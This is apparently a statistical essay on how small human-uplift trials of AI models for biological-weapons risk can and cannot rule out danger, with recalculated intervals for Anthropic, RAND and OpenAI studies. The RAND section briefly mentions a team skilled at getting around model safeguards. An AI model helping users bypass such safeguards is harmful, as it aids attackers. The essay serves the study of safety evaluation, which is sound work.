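Fieller's method, a standard technique for the ratio of two means, avoids the logarithmic approximation. The analyst takes a candidate ratio, multiplies the control mean by it, and tests whether the product differs significantly from the model arm's mean. The interval consists of all the candidates that pass. If "±" is a standard deviation, the three approaches compare as follows:

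| Method | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms with 1.96 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Logarithms with the t-distribution | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Fieller's method with the t-distribution | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |

The upper bound for Sonnet 4 is below 2.8 in every row, but with eight people per arm instead of nine, Fieller's method would put it at about 2.85. If "±" is a 95% half-width, the same method gives intervals of 1.6 to 5.4 for Opus 4 and 1.0 to 3.6 for Sonnet 4, so the trial would not exclude even a ratio of 5 for Opus 4.

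If "±" were a standard error, Fieller's method would give no upper limit for the ratio. A control mean of 25 with a standard error of 13 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dividing by a number that might be zero can produce a ratio of any size. The logarithmic formula would still give an upper limit of 7.6, which obscures this problem.

Unlike the other methods, a bootstrap would reflect any skew in the scores, such as that caused by one very strong control participant. But it requires the individual scores, which Anthropic hasn't published in numerical form, and nine people per arm are probably too few for it anyway.

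### How many people a clear answer would need

Suppose Anthropic had run a larger trial and got the same averages, with the same spread of individual scores. For the upper bound to fall below 2.8, the logarithmic interval must extend no more than ln(2.8 ÷ 2.53), or 0.1014, above the estimate. If "±" is a standard deviation, the squared relative standard deviations of the two arms add up to (13 ÷ 25)² + (13 ÷ 63)², or 0.313. The number of people needed in each arm is then:

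n = 1.96² × 0.313 ÷ 0.1014² ≈ 117

A one-sided bound lowers the number to 83. If "±" is a 95% half-width, individual scores are more spread out and the two-sided number rises to about 274.

These figures are based on the new trial giving an estimate of exactly 2.53 again. If 2.53 is the true ratio, about half of all trials would give a higher estimate and miss the target. For an 80% chance of meeting it, the one-sided design needs about 190 people per arm, roughly twenty times as many as Anthropic had.

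Such a trial would be a poor use of money if its only purpose were to show that 2.53 is less than 2.8. Models change every few months, and once a developer has built stronger safeguards, it can apply them for less than the cost of recruiting 380 people for two days each. The small trial was adequate for a model like Opus 4 if the developer was prepared to treat an unclear result as a reason for caution, but it is much less adequate as grounds for leaving safeguards off.

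### Graders

All these intervals reflect only random variation in who took part. They don't account for how the results might change with different graders or a different rubric, or for whether the task was the right one.

The intervals already include some grading error. If a grader is a little generous to one plan and a little harsh to the next, the scores spread out and the standard deviation grows. Consistent strictness doesn't change the standard deviation, so the intervals don't capture it. If the graders had given every plan five points fewer, the averages would have been 20% and 58%, and the ratio would have been 2.9. With five points more, it would have been 2.3. The gap between the arms is 38 points in both cases, but the stricter grading would put Opus 4 over the rule-out threshold and the more lenient grading would put it well below.

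Anthropic doesn't report how many people at Deloitte graded each plan or how closely they agreed, even though in the same card it describes a set of 33 questions on biological weapons as having "low scoring reliability due to human grading". In February it reported that Sonnet 3.7 beat experts on 17 of those questions, and in May it reported 18 for the same model. A discrepancy of one question is small, but graders in an uplift trial judge whole plans, which leaves more room for disagreement.

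The remedy is to have several people grade each plan without seeing one another's marks. In a trial Anthropic reported in February 2026, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs wrote reports on new laboratory workflows. According to Anthropic, several experts evaluated the reports independently, and the model arm scored about twice as high as the control arm. With two or more marks per report, a developer can calculate how much of the spread comes from the graders and include it in the interval.

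### The rubric

In February 2025, Anthropic reported two trials of Sonnet 3.7. People recruited by an outside firm averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. Both pairs give a ratio of about 2.1. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since the two groups presumably differed in background and familiarity with Claude.

Three months later, Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 under an updated rubric from Deloitte, more than a quarter below the same model's earlier ratio. It didn't publish the new averages, so it is unclear whether this figure covers both groups. If "±" denotes a standard deviation, the drop is 1.7 times the standard error for Opus 4 on the logarithmic scale. Revising the rubric therefore changed the result about as much as a fairly unlucky sample of participants would.

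Restating the old result was right, because anyone comparing the two system cards would otherwise think the ratio had risen only from 2.1 to 2.53. On a single rubric, it rose from 1.53 to 2.53. The updated rubric may also describe the task's real steps more accurately.

Anthropic kept the thresholds at 2.8 and 5 when the rubric changed. If the new rubric lowered every model's ratio in the same proportion, the old one would have given Opus 4 a ratio of about 3.5, well above the rule-out threshold of 2.8. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether it would have. Anthropic derived the thresholds from an analysis of real-world risk, so we can't assume they fit one rubric better than the other.

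Thresholds can also change. For its virology protocol trials, Anthropic at first treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of growing capability. It later lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work. Claude Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the original threshold. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but changes like this affect the conclusion more than anything in the confidence interval does.

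### The task

The trial measured how well people write a plan. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift on such a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Even a precise ratio from a thousand participants would have to be translated into real-world uplift.

Ho and Berg argue that even a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and may underestimate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic procedures. It reported no evidence of uplift, but also that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. When the control arm succeeds at nearly everything, a model has little room to help, and the ratio will be close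 to 1 however good the model is.

### What Anthropic did with the result

Anthropic didn't publish an interval for Opus 4, but it acted much as if it had calculated one, applying the ASL-3 safeguards even though the model's ratio was under the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure was necessary, and that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold. Ho and Berg criticise how little developers disclose about these tests, but they consider the precaution largely justified.

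The decision to release Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards depended more on sound evidence. Specialists at Deloitte who questioned the model found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, which supports the decision. The automated tests were less clear. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic's rules call for additional evaluation when a score is between 0.5 and 0.8. The uplift trial was the obvious choice for that evaluation, but the upper bound on its uplift ratio was somewhere between 2.5 and 3.6, depending on what "±" means and how the bound is calculated.

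The decision was probably still correct, because the specialists' view and the direct comparison with Opus 4 both support it. In the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it was reserving its more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, to decide whether they needed ASL-2 or ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 was still under ASL-2 then, and Anthropic supported this with the same score of 42% ± 11%.

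## What effects small trials can detect

Readers need only the arm sizes from the system card to calculate a trial's minimum detectable effect. The result is in standard deviations, so they can calculate it even for trials whose scores Anthropic hasn't published.

### The formula for two means

For a comparison of two average scores, the World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives the usual formula:

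minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, assumed to be the same in both arms, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each arm. The 2.8 multiplies the standard error of the difference between the arms, so a trial has 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level when the true effect is about 2.8 times that standard error.

Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* splits 2.8 into 1.96 + 0.84. A result is significant if the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all estimates would fall below that threshold, so power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

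The multiplier of 2.8 depends on the chosen power and is unrelated to Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 2.8, which is an uplift ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, recommends at least 95% power, which raises the multiplier to at least 3.6.

In small trials the multiplier is larger, because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from a few scores. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, therefore uses the t-distribution for both parts of the sum in its formula. The multiplier rises from 2.8 to about 3.0 with nine people per arm, and to about 3.2 with seven in one arm and three in the other.

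### Detectable effects in Anthropic's trials

The table applies both versions to four comparisons from Anthropic's system cards. The effects are in standard deviations, for 80% power.

| Comparison | People | With 2.8 | With the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 against control | about 9 and 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 against control | 10 and 11 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview against control | 12 and 6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
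| Claude Mythos 5 against control (chemists) | 7 and 3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Anthropic reported 8–10 people per arm for the 2025 trial, and nine is the middle of that range. The smallest detectable effect would be 1.5 standard deviations with eight people per arm and 1.3 with ten.

These are large effects. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with the model outscores 92% of the control arm when the effect is 1.4 standard deviations, and almost 99% when it is 2.2. J-PAL cites a common rule of thumb that 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A trial with nine people per arm would have about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8.

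But that rule of thumb comes from social psychology laboratory experiments on undergraduates, and AI models can have much larger effects than those experiments usually find. If "±" in the 2025 trial denotes a standard deviation, people with Opus 4 scored 2.9 standard deviations above the control arm. A small trial is reasonable when researchers expect an effect that large.

If the standard deviation in that trial is 13 percentage points, the detectable effect of 1.4 standard deviations is about 18 points. The control arm averaged 25%, so the model would have to raise the average to about 43%, an uplift ratio of about 1.7. If 13 points is instead the half-width of a 95% interval, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the detectable effect is 28 points, or a ratio of 2.1.

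Sonnet 4 raised the average by 17 points, which could still be statistically significant even though it is slightly below the minimum detectable effect of 18. If the standard deviation is 13, an observed gap in a trial like this one only needs to exceed about 13 points to be significant. The minimum detectable effect is higher because it refers to the true effect, and it allows for the observed gap being smaller than that by chance.

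Assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 critical failures, the virology trials could detect a difference of about 3.7 failures between Mythos Preview and its control arm, and 3.3 between the ten people who had Opus 4.6 and the ten who had Opus 4.5. The averages of the two Opus groups were one failure apart. If that were the true difference between the models, a comparison of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in seven. Detecting it reliably would take 100 people per arm, according to a quick rule in Columbia University's guide that divides 16 by the square of the effect in standard deviations.

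These figures assume that nobody in the control arm uses an AI model. When some do, J-PAL divides the detectable effect by the difference between the arms in the share of people who had the treatment. If two of nine control participants used a chatbot that helped them as much as the tested model would have, the difference in shares falls from 1 to 7/9, and the detectable effect rises from 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations.

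### Detecting an effect without measuring it

A trial may have nearly 100% power to detect an effect and still give only a rough estimate of its size. With nine people per arm, the 95% interval for the difference extends about one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, whether the effect is large or small. An estimated effect of three standard deviations is therefore clearly distinguishable from zero, but its interval runs from about two to four.

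In the Opus 4 trial, for example, the gap was 38 points. If "±" is a standard deviation, that gap is more than six standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one in ten thousand trials. But the 95% interval runs from 25 to 51 points, which is too wide to show whether the model was below the rule-out threshold.

Larger studies can have the same problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology tasks. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models almost certainly helped, but the upper end of the interval is 2.6 times the lower end. If a developer's policy set a limit between those two values, this result wouldn't settle whether the models exceeded it.

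### Success or failure

Counting only successes and failures discards information that small trials usually need. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the t-test on the scores gave a p-value of 0.08. Comparing the number of plans without critical failures, two in one arm and four in the other, gave a p-value of 0.63.

That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, the standard method for comparing success rates in small groups. Suppose four of ten people with the model succeed and none of the ten in the control arm do. If the model made no difference, any four of the twenty people were equally likely to be the ones who succeeded. There are 4,845 ways to choose four people from twenty, and in 210 of them all four have the model, so the probability of this result is 210 ÷ 4,845, or 4.3%. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all four are in the control arm, so its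 p-value is 8.7%.

With five successes, the numbers are 252 out of 15,504, which gives a two-sided p-value of 3.3%. Five successes against none are therefore statistically significant, but four are not. If people without the model always fail, each person using it must have about a 58% probability of success for the trial to have an 80% chance of at least five successes among ten people.

The requirement rises quickly if anyone in the control arm succeeds:

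| Successes among 10 controls | Successes needed among 10 with the model, two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |

The one-sided column applies when researchers decide in advance to look only for improvement. This is defensible in a safety test because the concern is whether a model helps attackers. If no one in the control group succeeds, a one-sided test lowers the treatment group success rate needed for 80% power from 58% to about 48%.

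Fisher's test also produces false positives less often than the nominal 5%. Successes come in whole numbers, so the p-value jumps from 8.7% to 3.3% and never equals 5%. If the true success rate is 20% in both arms of ten, the two-sided test gives a false positive in about 0.8% of trials. A developer who considers false negatives the worse error is then using a test that limits false positives far more strictly than intended.

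### When success is rare

A given proportional improvement is much harder to detect when success rates are low. In each row of this table, the model triples the success rate.

| Success rate without the model | With the model | Power with 10 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 25% | 24 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.6% | 144 |
| 1% | 3% | practically zero | 784 |

The power figures are for Fisher's two-sided test. The last column uses a quick formula from Columbia University's guide, 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. Fisher's test needs somewhat more people than the formula gives.

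A trial's power depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants. By another of the guide's formulas, detecting a tripled success rate takes about 8 successes in the control arm and 24 in the model arm. The control arm would need about 40 participants to produce 8 successes if 20% of them succeed, but about 800 if only 1% do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a much larger laboratory trial, was still underpowered because completion rates were unexpectedly low.

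This is a particular problem for weapons-related tasks, which are hard by design. If Anthropic's 2025 trial had counted only plans without critical failures, neither group would have had any successes, and the p-value would have been 1.

The argument for a strict outcome is that an attacker needs a plan that works, so a higher score for a plan that would still fail doesn't lead to harm. Developers can avoid choosing between outcomes by reporting the score, the number of critical failures and the number of people who succeeded. The score and the number of failures provide the statistical power, and the number of successes shows how close people came to the outcome that matters. But researchers should name the main outcome in advance, because each extra comparison is another chance for a false positive.

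### The smallest possible p-value

Some trials are so small that even the most extreme result can't be significant. This is easiest to see with a permutation test, which counts the ways of dividing the same scores between the groups, as in the calculation for the ten chemists. In the most extreme result, everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. Only one division produces that result, so its one-sided p-value is 1 divided by the number of divisions.

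| Group sizes | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 7 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| 6 and 12 | 18,564 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The Mann-Whitney test, a common permutation test that uses the ranks of the scores, has the same limits. GraphPad, a statistics software company, says it has "zero power" with three observations in each group, because the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. According to GraphPad's *How the Mann-Whitney test works*, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total.

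The limit on how small a p-value can be soon stops mattering as groups grow, and with groups of six and twelve people the smallest possible p-value is tiny. But false positives may still be rarer than the nominal level suggests. *Nonparametric tests* (2014), a column in *Nature Methods*, gives an example with groups of six and four in which a test at the 5% level has a real false-positive rate of 3.8%.

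A t-test has no such floor, so it can give a p-value of 0.001 with three scores in each group if the scores within each group are close together. But it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and three scores are too few to check that assumption. The true difference must also be very large for the test to have 80% power, about 3.1 standard deviations with three scores in each group and about 3.9 with two in one group and three in the other.

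Anthropic's crop-protection exercises had groups of these sizes. They compared specialist teams with generalist teams, and every team had the model, so they measured how much specialist knowledge still mattered, not uplift itself. In the exercise for Mythos 5.1, even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.10. The specialists were only marginally ahead, and Anthropic reports that the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. This result is consistent with Anthropic's reading that the model largely closes the expertise gap, but with only five teams, it could easily have occurred even if a moderate gap remained.

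The earlier exercise, for Mythos 5, had only six teams but provides some evidence against a large specialist advantage on this task. Anthropic reports that two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. The one-sided p-value for generalists being better is between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on where the third generalist team placed, so the exercise doesn't show that they were better. But if specialists truly had an advantage of one standard deviation, and scores followed a bell curve, at least two generalist teams would outscore every specialist team only about 3% of the time. With so few teams, one very good or very bad team could change this conclusion.

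### Why significant results exaggerate

When a trial has low power, the estimates that reach significance are usually too large, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a trial like Anthropic's has nine people per arm and a standard deviation of 13 points, and the model truly adds 5 points. An estimate needs to be around 13 points to be significant, so the trial can find significant uplift only if its estimate is more than twice the true effect.

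The table shows how the exaggeration shrinks as power increases in such a trial.

| True gain | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 15 points | 2.9 times |
| 10 points | 34% | 16 points | 1.6 times |
| 15 points | 63% | 18 points | 1.2 times |
| 20 points | 87% | 21 points | 1.1 times |

In a small trial, statistically significant estimates have almost the same average size whether the true gain is 5 points or 15. Readers who learn only that the trial found a significant gain of about 16 points can't tell which of these is the true gain.

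When a trial has very low power, a significant result may even show an effect in the wrong direction. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulated study with 6% power. Its significant estimates were on average 9.7 times the true effect, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

Low power is common in medicine too. van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect, and that a significant result at that power would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Estimates that only just reached significance were typically about 1.7 times the true effect. Most researchers design trials to have 80% or 90% power for a worthwhile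 benefit, but many treatments turn out to do less than that, so they don't blame the low power on poor planning.

The mechanism carries over to uplift trials because it depends only on power. Dividing every significant uplift estimate by 1.7 would still be a mistake, since that figure reflects how often medical treatments disappoint, and AI models may have larger effects. Van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that, even within medicine, other statisticians might reject treating a new trial as comparable with the thousands in the database. Their method also suits trials with at least about 60 participants.

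Comparisons between AI models have a similar problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined a language test with 147 questions. A comparison with the best existing model had 80% power only if the true improvement was at least about 5.3 percentage points. Papers that claimed progress on the test reported an average improvement of 1.7 points.

The bias comes from selection, which happens when a developer gives numbers only for significant results or when readers remember only those. If a developer publishes the estimate from every trial, significant or not, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. Anthropic published the averages for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4's gap was so far beyond the significance threshold that selection can hardly have inflated it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave no control average in the text, so readers can't tell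 whether the "significantly better" result was large or only just significant.

An exaggerated estimate in a safety test makes the developer more cautious, but it can also lead to a second trial that is too small. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* gives a medical example in which a first trial suggests that a drug cuts a risk by 35%, when the true reduction is 8%. Researchers calculate from that figure that 500 patients will be enough to confirm the result, and the second trial detects no effect.

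The same could happen with uplift. Suppose a model truly adds 10 points and a first trial finds a significant gain of 16. A developer who sized a follow-up to detect 16 points with 80% power would recruit about 12 people per arm, but detecting 10 points with the same power takes about 28. With 12, the power is about 44%, so the follow-up would probably find no significant uplift. The developer might then conclude that the first result was a false alarm and relax safeguards even though the uplift is real.

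## When a null result is evidence of safety

A developer that wants to release a model with ordinary safeguards needs evidence that the model's uplift is small. A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect, or of no event of the kind researchers were looking for. It can provide that evidence, but only weakly if the trial is too small to detect a dangerous effect, because such a trial will usually give a null result even when the effect exists.

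*Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* distinguishes null results that are "absence of evidence", where the trial can't show whether there is an effect, from those that are "evidence of absence", where the data show there is none. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish the two, because both produce a large p-value. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* quotes a 2019 commentary in *Nature* that urged scientists never to conclude there is "no difference" just because a p-value is above 0.05.

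The confidence interval does distinguish them. Suppose a developer has decided that an uplift of 10 points on a 100-point rubric would be dangerous, and consider four possible trials:

| Estimated uplift | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? | Excludes 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −18 to 22 | No | No |
| 2 points | −4 to 8 | No | Yes |
| 5 points | 1 to 9 | Yes | Yes |
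| 15 points | 5 to 25 | Yes | No |

The developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" after either of the first two trials, although the first is compatible with uplift of more than twice the dangerous amount. The third trial found significant uplift but is still evidence of safety, because its whole interval is below 10.

### Testing against a margin

Medical researchers developed this approach to show that two treatments, such as a generic drug and the original, work about equally well. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to such trials, explains that only an infinite sample could show exact equality. Researchers therefore choose a margin, Δ, and call the treatments equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. A non-inferiority trial checks only one end of this range, to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by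 more than Δ.

A safety test also needs only one side, since a model that hinders attackers is not a danger. If U is the true uplift and M is the smallest uplift that the developer considers harmful, the two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: U ≥ M
- alternative hypothesis: U < M

An ordinary trial starts by assuming that the model makes no difference, but this test starts by assuming that the model is dangerous. The developer can reject that assumption only if the upper bound of the interval is below M. For a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous model safe, the upper bound should come from a two-sided 90% interval, a method that *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* recommends. A two-sided 95% interval halves that chance to 2.5%.

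The change of starting point also means that a small sample no longer favors the developer. Recruiting fewer people makes a developer more likely to be able to report "no significant uplift" in an ordinary test, but it makes a test against a margin harder to pass because it widens the interval.

For an 80% chance of passing, each arm needs about this many people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores:

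n ≈ 12.4 × σ² ÷ (M − U)²

With a standard deviation of 13 points and a margin of 10, a trial needs 21 people per arm to show that uplift is below the margin if the model provides none. It needs 84 if the true uplift is 5 points, and 524 if it is 8. Models have become more helpful, so a trial size that was once large enough to show that uplift was acceptable may now be far too small.

According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, researchers should specify and justify the margin before the trial, since it expresses a judgement about which differences matter. A developer that chose the margin after seeing the data could always set it just above the upper bound of the interval. The article also says the margin should be smaller than the proven advantage of the existing treatment over a placebo, because otherwise a new drug that does nothing could pass. A comparable limit for uplift might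 be the advantage that people get from a human expert's advice. With a larger margin, a model could pass even if it helped an attacker as much as the expert would.

Anthropic's rule-out threshold of 2.8 for the uplift ratio was a margin of this kind, and Anthropic set it in advance. But Anthropic compared it with the estimate when it should have used the upper bound.

### A precedent in drug regulation

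Regulators have used upper bounds to limit harms as well as to compare benefits. In December 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on new diabetes drugs, because people with diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes the rule. A company compares the rates of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths between people taking the new drug and controls. For approval, the upper bound of the 95% interval for the risk ratio must be below 1.8. If it is between 1.3 and 1.8, the company must run another safety trial after the drug goes on sale.

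The company can't pass by running a small trial and finding no harm. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* lists underpowered studies among the outcomes that prevent approval. If a drug is harmless, the company needs about 90 heart attacks, strokes and deaths across two equal arms for an 80% chance of getting the upper bound below 1.8, and about 460 for the same chance of getting it below 1.3.

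As *Report from the 1st Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* points out, FDA guidance is a recommendation and not legally binding, but it led to many large trials. The numbers would not apply directly to AI. Heart attacks are common enough to count, whereas an uplift trial must substitute a written plan or a laboratory exercise for the harm itself, and a model may be out of date before a large trial ends. The two-step structure would transfer more easily. A developer could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the upper bound was low, and with stronger safeguards and a follow-up trial if it was somewhat higher.

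### When a trial could not have found an effect

A large sample doesn't help if the trial is insensitive to the effect. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls this a lack of assay sensitivity and lists it, alongside small samples, as a reason why failing to find a difference doesn't show non-inferiority. In an uplift trial, this can happen because the model refuses to answer or the task is so easy that everyone succeeds. Researchers could check for it by giving another group help known to work, such as an expert adviser. If that group did no better than the control arm, the trial would be a poor test of the model too.

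Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot of 2024 was too small as well as too easy. If Anthropic split the group evenly, the pilot had 80% power to detect only true effects of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. Anthropic correctly treated the lack of measured uplift as inconclusive. It described the experiment as "very small", wrote that it gave no strong evidence either way, and went on to co-sponsor a larger study.

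### RAND's red-team study

Two studies from January 2024 shaped the early debate about AI and biological weapons, and both reported no significant difference between participants with and without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, describes teams of three that played attackers and planned a hypothetical attack. The main comparison had 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and a different language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

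Eight experts rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the two ratings and took the square root, so that a plan rated very low on either would get a low overall score. The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the four without averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 with a p-value of 0.64.

Mouton and colleagues give no confidence interval, but they publish every team's score and a t-value of −0.49. Dividing the estimated difference of −0.22 points by this t-value gives a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 0.8. Comparing only teams that had the same scenario gives an interval from −1.4 to 1.0.

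Even with only 12 teams, the data make it unlikely that these models raised the average plan's score by more than about one point, which on RAND's scale is the difference between "significant flaws" and "multiple flaws". If the researchers had set a margin of one point in advance, the study would have passed, though narrowly under the second method. They set no margin, so whether a gain of 0.8 points would have mattered remains open.

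The report overstates the study's power. It says the sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If the true difference were 1.0, a study this size would detect it only about half the time, and 80% power requires a true difference of about 1.4. The report also says that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large, but even with ten times as many teams, the study would detect it only about a third of the time.

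Refusals are a more serious limitation. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on internet searches, and the researchers didn't test models without safeguards. The null result therefore applies to those models with their safeguards in place, and doesn't show what an attacker could learn by getting around the safeguards.

Who was on a team also seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The researchers added three teams with different backgrounds, all with a model. Two, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst plans of the 15. The third, skilled at getting around safeguards, produced the best plan, but the researchers attributed its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. Differences like these widen the interval, and with only four control teams, one unusual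 team can move the average considerably.

The RAND report's key findings place attack planning beyond the models' abilities, but near the end the researchers write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", which fits the data better. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also judged that RAND may have overstated its results when it announced that language models don't increase the risk of an attack. The study had measured only people's ability to write a plan.

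### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. In each group, the researchers randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts assigned GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, and graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm it came from.

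Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI added in a footnote that the result would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy.

The discrepancy comes from a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who runs 50 tests at the 5% level will get 2.5 false positives on average if the model makes no difference to anything. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups. If it counted all 50 combinations, each p-value had to be below 0.001. With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, this stricter threshold raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7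 to about 1.2 standard deviations.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because it is meant for researchers who search through many possible effects without a prior hypothesis, but this study had an obvious main question, which was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He added that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect, especially with groups of 25.

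He was right on both points. OpenAI wrote that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives in such tests, yet it used a correction that reduces false positives but increases false negatives. It could have named total accuracy as the main outcome in advance and applied the correction only to the other outcomes.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the stronger ones happened to be in the GPT-4 arm, they would have tended to score higher on every task. He also noted that on one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of 25 without it. The two-sided p-value for that difference is 0.35 by Fisher's exact test.

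The phrase "at most a mild uplift" needs an upper bound to support it, and OpenAI didn't report one. We can roughly estimate it if the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88. For that gain to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, its standard error can't be more than about 0.52, so the upper bound is no higher than about 1.8 points. But OpenAI wrote that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous, so nobody could say whether the study had excluded a dangerous effect.

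The RAND and OpenAI results were both "not statistically significant", but the underlying data were quite different. Walsh observed that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. The OpenAI result would then have been evidence of uplift, and the RAND result evidence that the models made plans slightly worse.

### What later models showed

Within two years, the evidence from written plans had changed. In a footnote to its September 2025 post, Anthropic contrasts its results with RAND's null result from a similar design. Participants with access to Claude Opus 4 scored far higher than the control arm, and Anthropic concluded that models were showing clearer warning signs. Zhang and colleagues later found a large gain for novices on biology tasks. The laboratory evidence is less clear, because the much larger 153-person trial had a null primary result.

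*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND publication, reports dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory procedure relevant to weapons. Brent and McKelvey argue that such models could already guide a motivated user, and that flawed safety assessments may create false reassurance. The dialogues had no control arm, so they don't measure how much better people would do with the models' guidance.

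The 2024 studies may still have been right about the models they tested. RAND used models available in the summer of 2023, and its researchers advised monitoring later ones. A null result for one model is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe, even when the interval is narrow.

### No successes in ten attempts

Some null results are counts of zero. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists without a weapons background up to 16 hours each to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Anthropic said beforehand that it would consider the result notable if one participant produced a plan that graders judged both credible and substantially uplifted by the model, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models, but no plan qualified.

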